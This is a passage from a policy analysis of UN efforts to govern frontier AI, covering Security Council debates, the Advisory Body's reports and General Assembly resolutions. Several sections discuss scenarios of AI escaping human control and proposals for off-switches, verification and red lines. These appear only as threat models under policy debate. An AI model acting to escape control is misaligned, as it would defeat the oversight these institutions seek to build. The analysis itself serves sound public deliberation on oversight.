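China's representative said that, in the face of scientific progress, one should neither sit idle nor "stop eating for fear of choking". Applied to AI, the proverb means that danger is no reason to give the technology up. He supported risk assessment, testing and stricter management of riskier categories of system, and objected again to rules written by a small number of countries. Both he and Blinken recalled that presidents Biden and Xi had agreed the previous month that humans must control any decision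 to use nuclear weapons. This limit on the use of AI was the most concrete restraint on the technology that the two leading AI powers had accepted together.

Russia repeated that the Council was not "the appropriate format for considering AI as an individual subject". Its representative accused the United States of writing rules for others while exempting itself, and pointed out that Washington had blacklisted four Russian technology companies eight days earlier. He said it was premature even to discuss rules of responsible behaviour for weapons that use AI.

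South Korea's representative distinguished two dangers, human abuse of AI and "AI being out of human control", and proposed international cooperation against both. Ecuador wanted to prevent misuse "without restricting innovation in the process". Algeria demanded a binding framework, but only for military AI that violates international law. Guterres renewed his call for a ban on autonomous weapons. He came closer to calling for limits on AI development when he said that no country should "design, develop, deploy, or use" military AI in armed conflict in breach of international law. That rule would cover military AI from the design stage, but not civilian frontier models. The meeting closed without a decision.

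### September 2025: Bengio's warning and the American rejection

South Korea convened the third meeting on 24 September 2025 as an open debate, in which countries outside the Council may also speak. President Lee Jae-myung presided. According to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), South Korea's concept note listed questions for the debate, none of them about loss of control: how states could use AI and guide its development to advance peace, how the Council could help ensure that AI is applied responsibly, which risks of misuse were most immediate, and how the Council could strengthen existing initiatives.

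Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, raised it anyway. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. In his briefing, transcribed in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he made a four-step argument.

1. If past trends continue, some AI systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks in as little as five years, or perhaps ten. Companies have begun using AI to do AI research, which could shorten that.
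2. Scientists do not know how to design systems that will reliably follow instructions and not harm people.
3. If capabilities pass the human level before scientists find out, AI could come to "operate irreversibly outside of anyone's control, putting humanity as a whole at risk".
4. Governments should plan for this even if its probability is small.

The first step is an extrapolation, and Bengio said he had no crystal ball. The second describes the current state of the science, which LeCun's briefing had not addressed. The third step leads to the fourth because of irreversibility, since governments can't learn from a mistake they can't correct.

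Bengio wanted far more research into AI that is safe by design, and he wanted governments to be able to see and control what companies do. He also asked for technical means of verification, in hardware and software, because countries that distrust each other will sign only agreements they can check. He told the Council that he had joined more than 200 people that week in supporting international red lines, but he did not say what the lines should forbid. Bengio had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but he did not ask the Council for one. His premises would support a pause, because if nobody can make such a system safe and its escape would be permanent, the plainest precaution is not to build it yet. The Council returned to loss of control in 2026.

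Yejin Choi of Stanford criticised the industry for relying on one method, training ever larger models on ever more data. She asked governments to fund smaller systems that learn from less data, as children do, so that more countries could build them. If such systems succeeded, they would also weaken any cap on computing power, since dangerous capabilities might no longer need enormous training runs.

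Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke for the United States. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control", he said, according to the official summary, United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Nine months earlier, the US secretary of state at the time had told the Council that it should eventually enforce norms on AI.

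Kratsios argued that broad overregulation stifles innovation and encourages centralisation, which raises the danger that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". He said that "bureaucratic management" will not produce good outcomes, which depend on free citizens, cooperation among statesmen and sovereign nations. He listed "so-called existential risk", together with social equity and climate catastrophism, among ideological fixations that obstruct progress.

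Kratsios's point about tyranny deserves the most attention because Bengio feared the same thing. Bengio had warned that advanced AI could give a few companies, countries or individuals overwhelming economic, political or military power. He expected this to happen if governments left companies to themselves, while Kratsios expected it if an international authority took charge. Both dangers are possible. The one Kratsios described is a fair objection to an agency that would control AI itself, but a weaker objection to inspection or a shared rule that each state enforces at home. Kratsios labelled the concern about existential risk without arguing against it. He did accept some restraint, acknowledging that improper use of AI could weaken deterrence and promising that American national security systems would meet American legal standards.

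In a remark at odds with his country's position on the Council, Russia's representative described a race in which states try to outpace their rivals by advancing a "still unknown and uncontrolled technology" without matching efforts to make it safe. This race, he said, "could, like the arms race, pose an existential risk to humanity's future". No other permanent member criticised the pace of frontier development so directly in the three meetings. Russia is well behind the leaders in that race, so it has little to lose by criticising it, and its representative proposed nothing that would slow anyone down. He called for equal dialogue among states, respect for sovereignty and developers who obey national laws.

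China's vice minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called the Council's role in AI governance "indispensable". He wanted AI to remain under human control and condemned building "high fences around a small yard", a reference to American technology restrictions. Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, treated the arrival of superintelligence as settled. He said it was on the horizon and that there was "only one way forward, resilience", by which he meant learning to use the tools and embedding them safely in society. France repeated that no autonomous weapon should make life-and-death decisions.

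Lee was the only leader that day to argue expressly against turning back. He said it was "neither possible nor realistic to attempt to reverse technological progress like the Luddites", and that countries should compete for their own interests while cooperating for humanity's. Nobody in the chamber had proposed a reversal. A pause would leave every existing system in use, so Lee's argument does not rebut the case for a pause.

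A few smaller states asked for rules that would affect development. Sierra Leone wanted norms to hold governments and companies accountable for "deploying or developing" AI systems with a foreseeable risk of undermining peace. Such liability would restrain a cautious company, but it is weaker than a licence because the company still decides whether to go ahead. Panama called for an international framework covering development and deployment, with independent audits, and said in the same speech that the technology must continue to grow. Pakistan wanted to prohibit applications without meaningful human control. Its defence minister warned that AI lowers the threshold for using force and shortens the time for diplomacy, and cited the recent fighting with India. Poland, which was not a Council member, thought the Council could enforce limits on the use of AI against humans in war.

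South Korea convened the open debate on AI to give states "a platform [...] to exchange views", according to the United Nations' *(resumed) Open debate of the Security Council on Artificial intelligence*. Nobody presented a text to the members on 24 September. The chair suspended the meeting after three hours, with speakers still waiting, and the debate resumed on later days.

### May the Council act on AI?

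Most governments that objected to these debates thought another body was better suited to discuss AI, not that the Council lacked the legal power to do so. In 2023 Brazil argued that AI had developed mainly as a civilian technology, so treating it chiefly as a matter of peace and security was premature. Brazil preferred the General Assembly, where every member state has a seat. Ghana said that the wider UN membership had an equal stake in how AI evolves. Russia went further in 2025 and questioned the Council's mandate, saying it was difficult to see how "the generic topic of artificial intelligence" fitted a body responsible for peace and security.

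The Charter supports the view that the Council may act on AI. Article 39 lets the Council determine whether a "threat to the peace" exists, and no article defines the term. The Council has read it broadly. In 2014, resolution 2177 declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, although no state had attacked another and nobody had spread the disease on purpose. In 2004, resolution 1540 placed duties on every country to address the possibility that terrorists would obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, a danger that had not yet materialised. A threat can therefore be unintended, lie in the future, and come from no particular state. If the Council believed the evidence, an AI system that helps a terrorist design a pathogen would qualify, as would one that nobody can shut down.

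Opponents' best argument concerns evidence. Ebola had already killed thousands when the Council acted on it, and the effects of nuclear weapons were well known when it acted on them in 2004. The gravest claims about frontier AI in these three meetings were forecasts, and the Council's own briefers disagreed about them. Russia's demand in 2023 that experts first establish the nature and scale of the risks was reasonable on that point. Another difficulty is that declaring AI in general a threat to the peace would allow the Council to use its strongest powers on a technology found in hospitals and schools. The Council's discretion also has legal limits, as the appeals chamber of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Tadić case in 1995, though no court routinely checks whether the Council has exceeded them.

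The Council's legitimacy is also in question, because fifteen states would be writing rules for 193, and the five permanent members could veto any rule they opposed. Russia complained in 2025 that Western states have too many of the seats. This is a serious reason to prefer a treaty, but it applies equally to terrorism and nuclear proliferation, on which Russia has voted for binding resolutions. A government that compares the AI race to the arms race will also struggle to argue that AI falls outside a mandate for peace and security. On balance, the Council probably has the power to act against specific, well-evidenced dangers from frontier AI, but a much weaker claim to regulate the technology as a whole.

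The Council could take its mildest options without finding a threat to the peace. It could set up the working group that Zeng suggested, or ask the Secretary-General for the regular briefings on AI that Slovenia requested in 2025. Such decisions are normally procedural and therefore not subject to the veto.

In the 2025 debate, Morocco made a stronger proposal, for an approach similar to resolution 1540 that would keep AI capabilities from terrorists and other non-state groups. That resolution, adopted in 2004, requires every government to pass laws that stop such groups from making or acquiring weapons of mass destruction, and to control the materials. An AI version might require governments to guard the weights of dangerous models and check who buys advanced chips. How far it limited development would depend on how it defined a non-state actor. Resolution 1540 defines one as anyone who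 acts without "the lawful authority of any State". A rule about training frontier models that used this definition would cover private AI companies unless their governments had authorised them, which would amount to worldwide licensing. Morocco had only terrorists and similar groups in mind, and a text limited to them would not restrict the companies.

The Council could also act against a single country, as it did when it ordered Iran to suspend enrichment research in 2006. It could demand that a government suspend a particular training run and, if that government refused, forbid all other states to sell chips to the country. A compute cap for every country would be legally conceivable under Chapter VII, but it has no real precedent. The closest is Resolution 1540, which did not restrict governments' own nuclear programmes.

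Every option beyond the working group and the briefings requires all five permanent members to consent or at least abstain. Blinken's speech had suggested that the United States might one day do so for rules against misuse, but nobody could count on that after Kratsios's speech.

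## The High-level Advisory Body's reports, December 2023 and September 2024

On 26 October 2023, three months after telling the Security Council about a possible new UN entity, Guterres announced the High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its remit included working out what such an entity might do. He said that "without entering into a host of doomsday scenarios" it was already clear that malicious use of AI could weaken social cohesion and threaten democracy (UN press release, 2023).

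### Members and mandate

Guterres chose the 39 members from more than 2,000 nominations, made by governments and through a public call. They served for a year and, according to the UN, came from 33 countries. They included Omar Sultan Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, and Anna Abramova, who directs the AI centre at a Moscow university that trains diplomats, according to the UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023).

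The co-chairs were James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, and Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for AI. The members included Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft. Another member, Yi Zeng, had told the Security Council in July that AI carried a risk of human extinction. Jaan Tallinn, also a member, backed the six-month pause requested in a March 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute, which he had co-founded. The pause would have required some of the other members' companies to stop training.

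The UN AI Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), reprints the body's terms of reference. Guterres wanted a first report by the end of 2023 on the options for governing AI internationally. A second, due by 31 August 2024, "may provide detailed recommendations" on what a new international agency would do, what form it would take and when it could start. The word "may" left the members free to recommend no agency.

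The terms also required them to respect existing UN structures and "national, regional, and industry prerogatives". An agency that could halt a company's training run would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. Donors including the European Union, Germany, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom paid for the work. Neither the United States nor China is on the donor list.

### The interim report's ladder of functions

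The members published their first report on 21 December 2023, less than two months after they began. In the UN AI Advisory Body's *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, they avoided designing an institution and listed seven functions that somebody should perform, starting with the softest:

1. Assess where AI is heading, through an independent expert process that reports about every six months.
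2. Make national rules compatible with one another and with international norms, through a framework that UN members endorse.
3. Harmonise standards and methods of managing risk, for example by linking national AI safety institutes.
4. Help people develop and use AI for economic and social benefit, with common arrangements for testing, liability and disputes.
5. Share talent, computing power, data and open-source models, especially with poorer countries.
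6. Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses.
7. Hold states and companies to agreed norms, some of which might be binding.

On the sixth function, the members wrote that they could not rule out "rogue AI escaping control". They concluded that the world needs the capacity to monitor such dangers and respond to them rapidly, but not that anyone should build AI more slowly. On the seventh, they wrote, "We cannot rule out that legally binding norms and enforcement would be required". The UN press release listed "developing binding accountability norms" among the functions without that qualification.

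A table in the interim report divides the seven functions into 15 tasks and estimates how long each would take to set up. It lists 6 to 12 months for scientific assessment, a search for emerging risks and a classification of AI models by risk. Common standards and sharing AI's benefits would take 12 to 24 months, and negotiating binding or non-binding norms would take 24 to 36. Enforcement, emergency response and verification would each take 36 months.

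Several of these tasks relate to AI development. The risk classification would cover "existing and upcoming" models, and its top grade is "untenable", but the table does not specify what should happen to a model with that grade. Emergency response includes "off-switches", similar to the pause button that China's ambassador had wanted in July. Neither the table nor the ambassador specified who would control such a switch. Verification would extend to the design of AI systems, so inspectors could in principle examine a system before its release. However, they would check it against international law, which has no rule about training frontier models.

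The plan's order makes diplomatic sense, because inspectors need a rule to check and governments seldom accept a rule before they agree on the facts. But the plan leaves emergency response until last, so it works only if no emergency happens before then. Thirty-six months from publication is December 2026, and the UN still has no way to shut AI down and no one to inspect it.

### The seven recommendations

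For the final report, published in September 2024, the members held 18 expert sessions with more than 500 participants, received over 250 written submissions and met governments and other groups at more than 40 events. They called the result a "majority consensus" and did not expect any member to endorse every point, so the report does not show what Tallinn or Murati thought about any particular sentence.

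The advisory body identified a "global governance deficit". It looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the OECD's principles and the declaration from Britain's 2023 safety summit, and found that seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. It made seven recommendations to fill the gaps.

1. **A scientific panel.** Between 30 and 50 experts would publish an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, quarterly digests on how AI could help development, and occasional reports on new dangers. They would mainly draw together other people's research.
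2. **A policy dialogue.** Governments, companies and civil society would meet twice a year to compare rules and discuss the panel's findings. Governments could also report serious AI incidents that had overwhelmed their agencies, if they wished.
3. **A standards exchange.** International bodies had adopted 117 AI standards by mid-2024, up from 3 in 2018, yet "fairness", "safety" and "transparency" still had no agreed definitions. The exchange would keep a register, evaluate the standards and identify gaps, but would not write its own.
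4. **A capacity development network.** Linked training centres would teach officials to govern AI and give researchers and social entrepreneurs access to computing power and data.
5. **A global fund.** Donors would pay for shared computing, data sets and testing tools in countries that cannot afford them. The members estimated the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, less than 1% of private investment in AI in 2023.
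6. **A data framework.** A UN agency such as the one for trade law would start talks on common definitions, records of where training data came from, and model contracts for sharing it. The outcome need not be binding.
7. **An AI office.** A small team in the UN Secretariat would support the other six, advise the Secretary-General and keep the UN's many agencies consistent with one another.

The panel, the dialogue and the exchange go no further than the second of the five positions (common tests, standards and incident reports). They are mild even for that position, since they would not require any company to take a test or any government to report anything. The network and the fund would increase AI development by helping more people train models.

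The members' priorities are clearest in their proposals on computing power. None of the world's hundred most powerful computing clusters was in a developing country, and the members wanted to "put a floor under the AI divide", but they proposed no upper limit on computing power. They described one possible future in which ever fewer corporations produced ever larger models, and another in which a variety of small and medium-sized models came from many places. They wanted their recommendations to make the second more likely, but only by paying for alternatives, which would leave the largest developers free to continue as before.

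### Why the members did not recommend an agency

The members replied to Guterres's question that "we are not recommending this action currently". One reason was that their consultations had convinced them that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of verification and enforcement, and that governments had little interest in "an expensive new organization". Respondents to the interim report had told them that states would need treaty obligations before anyone could verify compliance. The members also wanted to concentrate on what the UN could achieve within a year. They did not know whether the future with AI would be utopian or dystopian.

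These reasons are mostly political. They explain why governments would not have created an agency in 2024, but they don't show that the world could do without one. The lack of a case for an agency is an odd reason to offer, because Guterres had asked these same 39 people to examine that case. The point about treaties is better, though the IAEA opened before there was a general ban for it to verify.

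The civil society organisations GPD and ECNL (2024) criticised the interim report for listing existing institutions without assessing how well they worked or how they would protect human rights. The final report partly addresses the first criticism with a chapter on what AI governance could borrow from elsewhere.

| Institution | What the members thought worth borrowing | Where they saw limits |
|---|---|---|
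| IAEA | States get help with nuclear technology in return for accepting inspection, and the Security Council stands behind the inspectors | Nuclear work needs particular materials, and states control much of it. AI weapons may be cheap and easy to hide |
| International Civil Aviation Organization | Countries can shut out airlines that fall below common safety standards | Aviation is a settled technology, and officials can easily separate civil from military aircraft |
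| Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 against money laundering | Members review one another, and failure costs a country its reputation, all without a treaty | No specific limit given |
| Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 | Finance officials watch for risks that could spread through the whole system | No specific limit given |
| CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Countries pool money, talent and equipment | AI research needs to be more spread out than experimental physics |
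| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | A shared scientific account makes agreement on policy possible | AI needs a panel built for the purpose |

Most of these institutions promote, standardise or monitor a technology. The members found a precedent in biology for limiting research. In 1975, scientists accepted limits on gene-splicing experiments. The rules required stricter containment for riskier work and in effect prohibited certain high-risk experiments if nobody could guarantee containment. Under the same principle, an AI company could train an ordinary model under ordinary security, but it would need much tighter security for a model that might help make weapons, and it could not carry out a training run if nobody could contain the result.

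The Advisory Body's members cited the continuing restrictions on human cloning as an example of a "red line", and wrote that AI research might one day need one too, which would mean a limit on development. They did not say when it might be needed, and they did not propose one.

### The conditions for a stronger body

The final report leaves the agency open for later. If AI's risks became "more serious, and more concentrated", the members wrote, governments might have to consider an institution with monitoring, reporting, verification and enforcement powers. They suggested three possible thresholds:

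- "the prospect of uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems being developed";
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state;
- signs of "superintelligence", which they said did not exist in the systems of 2024.

None of these conditions comes with a measurement, and no person or body is responsible for declaring that one has been met. The prospect of uncontrollable systems is especially open to dispute. Yann LeCun told the Security Council in December 2024 that future AI would remain under human control, and nine months later Yoshua Bengio told the Council that nobody knew how to ensure this. The Advisory Body's members had themselves written that no one understood AI well enough "to fully control its outputs or predict its evolution", so on a generous reading their first condition was already partly met when they published it.

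The thresholds resemble the danger signs that would trigger a conditional halt, but crossing them would not require any developer to stop. Governments would only begin to consider a new institution, much as Mozambique had proposed in 2023 that they begin negotiating a treaty. The members added that any decision "would, naturally, lie with Member States".

They also said an eventual agency could set safety standards, monitor systems that threaten international peace, investigate incidents, verify that states meet their obligations, coordinate emergency responses and promote peaceful uses. This goes well beyond the seven recommendations because it includes inspection. It does not include licensing, and the members did not suggest that the agency could order anyone to stop training a model. Like the IAEA, it would check whether states kept their promises, whether those were to report accidents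 or to limit training. The passage therefore amounts to the second position, though it leaves room for stronger ones under a future treaty.

The UN AI Advisory Body warned that, because AI systems are fast, autonomous and opaque, a response that waits for a threat to emerge may come too late. It proposed a "watching brief" for experts, in which the scientific panel would commission research on the question and the policy dialogue would share news of incidents. That could give governments earlier warning, but they would still need years to negotiate a treaty, hire inspectors and establish what those inspectors would inspect.

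### Red lines, thresholds and the absence of a pause

On weapons, the members took the third position, a ban on certain uses. They said it was essential to draw "clear red lines delineating unlawful use cases", including relying on AI to select and attack targets on its own. They urged governments to follow up on Guterres's call for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, which 120 states then supported in principle. They also asked states to require weapons manufacturers to review their designs, which would affect the development of military AI but not of civilian frontier models.

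The clearest reference to a limit on developing frontier AI is in a footnote. The members suggested that the policy dialogue could debate a "hardening" of global rules, and gave as one example "prohibitions on the development of uncontainable or uncontrollable AI systems". Such a rule would restrict development even if the developer never released the system, which went further than anything Guterres had demanded by then. The members did not say whether they favoured it.

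In another footnote, the members argued that a red line would hold only if the whole world accepted it and somebody monitored compliance. They also noted that any given AI system gets cheaper over time, but the most advanced ones, "arguably the most important to control", keep getting more expensive. That is one argument for a threshold based on training compute, since few companies could afford to cross it, but the members did not take the argument further.

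The final report does not mention a pause or moratorium on AI, or propose a compute cap. It comes closest in a comparison with the early nuclear age, when, "as now", leading scientists were among those who called most ardently for a limit on the new technology. The members did not say whether today's scientists are right. They named "risk thresholds and safety frameworks" as an early priority for the dialogue, but did not propose a duty to stop when a threshold is crossed.

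One likely reason for the silence is the group's membership. The text needed broad agreement among people from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, several governments and the pause movement, so it was unlikely to call for a pause.

### What the surveyed experts feared

The Advisory Body commissioned a survey, the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, to find out which harms experts expected. The office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy ran it from 13 to 25 May 2024 and received answers from 348 people in 68 countries. Staff invited people from their own contacts and the Advisory Body's, then added others from regions with few respondents. Almost exactly half the respondents came from the UN's Western group of countries. The percentages may not hold for AI experts in general because the sample was not random.

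On a five-point scale, 71% of respondents said they were concerned or very concerned that AI's harms would become substantially more serious or widespread over the next 18 months. Half had become more worried in the previous three months, and almost nobody had become less worried. Most respondents (74%) expected technical change to accelerate.

They then rated 14 kinds of harm. The percentages below combine the two highest ratings.

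| Harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to the integrity of information | 78% |
| States' use of AI in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from concentrated control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups | 72% |
| Discrimination, especially against marginalised communities | 67% |
| States' use of AI against individuals, such as mass surveillance | 65% |
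| Unintended autonomous actions, including loss of human control | 42% |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% |

Loss of control thus came second to last. Respondents outside the Western group worried about it more, with an average rating of 3.28 out of 5, compared with 2.95 within it. Women were more concerned than men about all 14 harms. People who had trained or developed AI were less concerned than other respondents about most of the harms.

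The survey asked about the period up to November 2025, so its results don't show that these experts dismissed catastrophic risk. Someone convinced that companies would lose control of an AI system in 2030 could truthfully have answered "not concerned". The question also combined loss of control with lesser failures, such as a program that manipulates its user, and asked for a level of worry, not a probability. The survey is decent evidence of what these experts thought was urgent in 2024, but it does little to show whether the world needs limits on development, which depends mostly on dangers further off.

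In August 2024 the members commissioned a second survey, of 121 people, but it covered only AI's benefits. About seven in ten respondents thought AI would probably give scientific discovery in richer countries a major boost within three years. Two thirds expected it to do nothing to reduce inequality.

### Criticisms and replies

Some of the international and civil society organisations that commented on the interim report wanted a new body with "muscle and teeth" that would go beyond coordination. The final report did not propose one, and it also gives people worried about catastrophe reason to object. The Advisory Body's members had met people who feared extinction, and they cited the 2023 statement on the subject, but they chose to concentrate on "near-term opportunities and risks". They sorted risks by who might suffer, which works well for risks to groups such as children or minorities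 but badly for a danger to everyone at once. Their list of vulnerabilities includes loneliness and "fake friends" but not losing control of an AI system.

The members replied to the demand for more ambition by saying they had asked themselves whether to concentrate on what seemed feasible or to "aim high", and had "resolved to do both". This is a fair defence of the first steps, because a panel and a dialogue that exist may achieve more than an agency that governments refuse to fund. But it is a weak answer on catastrophic risk. If nobody knows how likely an irreversible disaster is, that is a reason to prepare for it early, and the members had conceded that a late response might fail.

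Other critics feared that the UN was claiming too large a role. Tech Policy Press's *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* observed that the members had set out partly "to identify and claim a role for the UN". The legal scholar Backer (2024) called their work a "techno-bureaucratic product". Companies that responded to the consultation often asked for clear policies that used existing regulation and kept markets competitive.

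The members answered that governing every aspect of AI globally would be "impossible and undesirable", since states' interests diverge. They added that the UN need not perform every function itself and should step aside where others do better. Their recommendations are consistent with this, since none would let a UN official give orders to a company or a government, and the UN itself promoted the proposals as "light institutional mechanisms". Opponents of central control have more reason to watch the standards exchange, because the members noted that formal safety standards could one day give "an eventual agency" something to verify.

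The reports also cover a very broad range of subjects, including farm data, copyright, electricity use, school policy and autonomous weapons. A government could carry out most of the recommendations without discussing frontier models. The members defended this breadth by arguing that a general-purpose technology affects every field and that a regime has to include all countries to work. This argument has some merit, because the 118 countries outside the existing initiatives had little reason to join a body concerned only with a handful of American and Chinese companies, and the fund and the training network gave them one. But as a result of this breadth, the reports contained almost no specific requests of those companies.

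Governments quickly accepted the lighter proposals. World leaders took up several of them in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, according to the OECD. The General Assembly later created the scientific panel and the dialogue.

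## General Assembly decisions on AI, March 2024 to February 2026

Before world leaders took up the Advisory Body's lighter proposals in September 2024, the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI, one drafted by the United States and one by China. Assembly resolutions do not bind governments, but diplomats negotiate them word by word, so the wording is good evidence of what the 193 member states could accept.

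### The American resolution: "refrain from or cease the use"

The Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI on 21 March 2024, without a vote. More than 120 other states backed the American draft, according to UN News (2024).

The sentence closest to a prohibition is in paragraph 5 of the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (resolution 78/265, 2024). The Assembly called on all states and, "where applicable, other stakeholders", which would include companies, to "refrain from or cease the use" of AI systems that nobody could run without breaking international human rights law, or that create "undue risks" to people's human rights.

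A lawyer would probably conclude that this call does not cover development. The preamble lists eleven stages in the life of an AI system, with "development" and "use" as separate entries. The same paragraph that contains the call also demands respect for human rights "throughout the life cycle" of AI systems, so the drafters could have covered every stage, but they limited the call to stop to "use". If testers found that a company's new model could guide an amateur through making a lethal virus, paragraph 5 would give the company a reason not to run or sell that model, but no reason to refrain from training a stronger one.

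Two arguments support a broader reading. The first relies on the life-cycle phrase. A company that trains a model on stolen medical records violates people's privacy during development, which the Assembly asked it not to do. But the company could comply by using other data to build an equally capable model. The second argument is that a developer running a finished model internally, for instance to write code for the next one, is already using it. Paragraph 5 would then cover a dangerous model before its release, when a system that nobody controls could already do damage. The second argument is stronger, though it applies only once the model exists.

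The Assembly did not define "undue risks" or name anyone to identify them. On the scale of five positions, paragraph 5 counts as a request for a ban on certain uses, but it leaves each government to decide which ones.

For the development stage, the Assembly asked only for testing and reporting. Paragraph 6 encourages states to find and reduce risks "during the design and development and prior to the deployment and use" of AI, through measures "that promote innovation". It also encourages them to let users and outsiders report faults and incidents. Paragraph 2 adds that safety standards should "promote, not hinder, digital transformation". The risks in the preamble include discrimination, intrusions on privacy, accidents and malicious actors, but not loss of control. The resolution does not cover military AI.

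### China's resolution on capacity

The Assembly adopted resolution 78/311 on 1 July 2024, again without a vote. China proposed it and more than 140 countries co-sponsored it, according to Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024). It concerns capacity-building, the UN's term for helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and money to do something themselves.

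The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) reaffirms the American resolution but does not repeat its call to cease using certain systems. Its preamble adds the principle that states "should enjoy equal opportunities in the design, development, deployment, decommissioning and use" of AI. This could still allow some limits on development, such as a compute cap that applied to everyone, since opportunities would remain equal below the cap. A licence that only rich companies could afford would be harder to reconcile with the principle.

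The Assembly encouraged governments to include AI in their national development plans and invest in it. It encouraged richer countries to offer training, joint laboratories and technology "on mutually agreed terms", a phrase that lets the owner of the technology refuse. It also called for a "non-discriminatory business environment", repeating a phrase from the American resolution. China, which has repeatedly objected to American restrictions on chip exports, can cite that phrase in its favour, although neither resolution mentions chips.

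The resolution mostly encourages AI development, and its warnings about risk are mild and mainly general. The first operative paragraph includes "minimizing its risks" in the same sentence as "accelerating innovation". In another paragraph, the Assembly asks states to weigh benefits and risks when they expand the use of open-source AI.

### The Global Digital Compact and its drafts

The Global Digital Compact is an agreement on internet access, data, online safety and AI. The Assembly adopted it on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future. Negotiators published several drafts, and the part on AI became less specific over time. The table compares the zero draft, the first revision, the second revision (2024) and the final text.

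| Text | Scientific panel | Meeting on governance | Money for AI capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft | Reports every six months, with early warning "as necessary" | Annual dialogue that includes government AI safety institutes and promotes safety standards | A fund with a target of $100 million in 2025 |
| First revision | Reports at no fixed interval, and work on measures to reduce risks | Annual "contact group" of government experts responsible for AI safety | The same fund and amount |
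| Second revision, 26 June | Annual reports | Annual dialogue among member states | A fund with no target |
| Final text, 22 September | A panel, with the details left to later talks | A dialogue among governments and others, with the details left to later talks | A study of voluntary ways to raise money |

The contact group would have brought together the officials who best understood frontier models every year. They might have agreed on common tests, and perhaps on what to do when a model failed. The dialogue that replaced the group is open to everyone, which makes it fairer to countries without an AI safety institute but less suited to technical work.

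The commitment on safety standards was also weakened. In the second revision, governments still promised to support "interoperable norms, safety standards as well as risk management". In the final text, they promised to share good practice and promote common understanding, and left it to standards organisations to write standards that uphold safety. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, critics complained that successive revisions had made the Compact vaguer to secure consensus.

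No draft contained a limit on development, so these losses did not remove one. The zero draft mentioned "new risks for humanity, some of which are yet unknown", but its strongest remedies were shared standards and early warning. All the versions also favoured further AI development. The second revision encouraged partnerships to "facilitate AI model training and development", especially in poorer countries, and the final Compact kept that aim.

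### Resolution 79/325: how the draft changed

Costa Rica and Spain led another eight months of negotiation on the details that the Compact left open. They published a zero draft on 19 March 2025, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), a notice from a civil society project on digital policy. The draft asked for assessments of AI's "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts" and for "timely and adaptive outputs" (quoted in ICC (2025), a response from the International Chamber of Commerce). The final mandate omits the word "capabilities", which probably matters little because nobody can assess a model's risks without asking what it can do.

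In May the negotiators considered a 40-member panel appointed by an independent committee. States would have chosen half of the committee's members and the Secretary-General the other half, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). The panel would have reported twice a year to a "Plenary on AI". The next version dropped both the committee and the plenary, as CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* recorded. Dropping the plenary removed the feature most likely to grow into something stronger, because a standing plenary would have given states a permanent place to negotiate on AI.

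Negotiators repeatedly changed what the dialogue was meant to produce. The UN General Assembly's second revised draft called for a chapter on AI governance in a later review of the Compact. The third draft went further and called for a separate "Resolution on AI governance". The fourth, dated 17 July, replaced this with a negotiated "declaration". The final text provides only for consultations to agree on "common understandings". A resolution need not have limited AI development, but it would have required governments to decide what they wanted to say about it.

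Some rules became stricter. The second revised draft only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, whereas the final text requires it.

### What the resolution provides

The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, without a vote on 26 August 2025. Its preamble confines the resolution and the activities of both new bodies to "the non-military domain". An earlier draft excluded military AI from the resolution but did not mention the bodies' activities. The panel therefore has no mandate to assess autonomous weapons, but it can study a civilian model that escapes its developer's control. The resolution gives no rule for a general-purpose model that a company sells to both civilian customers and a defence ministry.

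**Clause 1** creates the Scientific Panel. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, so they do not take instructions from the governments that nominated them. They synthesise and analyse existing research, and publish one summary report a year plus shorter thematic briefs when they think these necessary. They choose two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and may set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. The co-chairs answer to the Assembly in discussions up to twice a year, and the panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue.

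The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a formula also used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The experts could write, for example, that a compute cap would probably delay a certain danger by two years and reduce benefits by a certain amount, but not that governments should adopt the cap.

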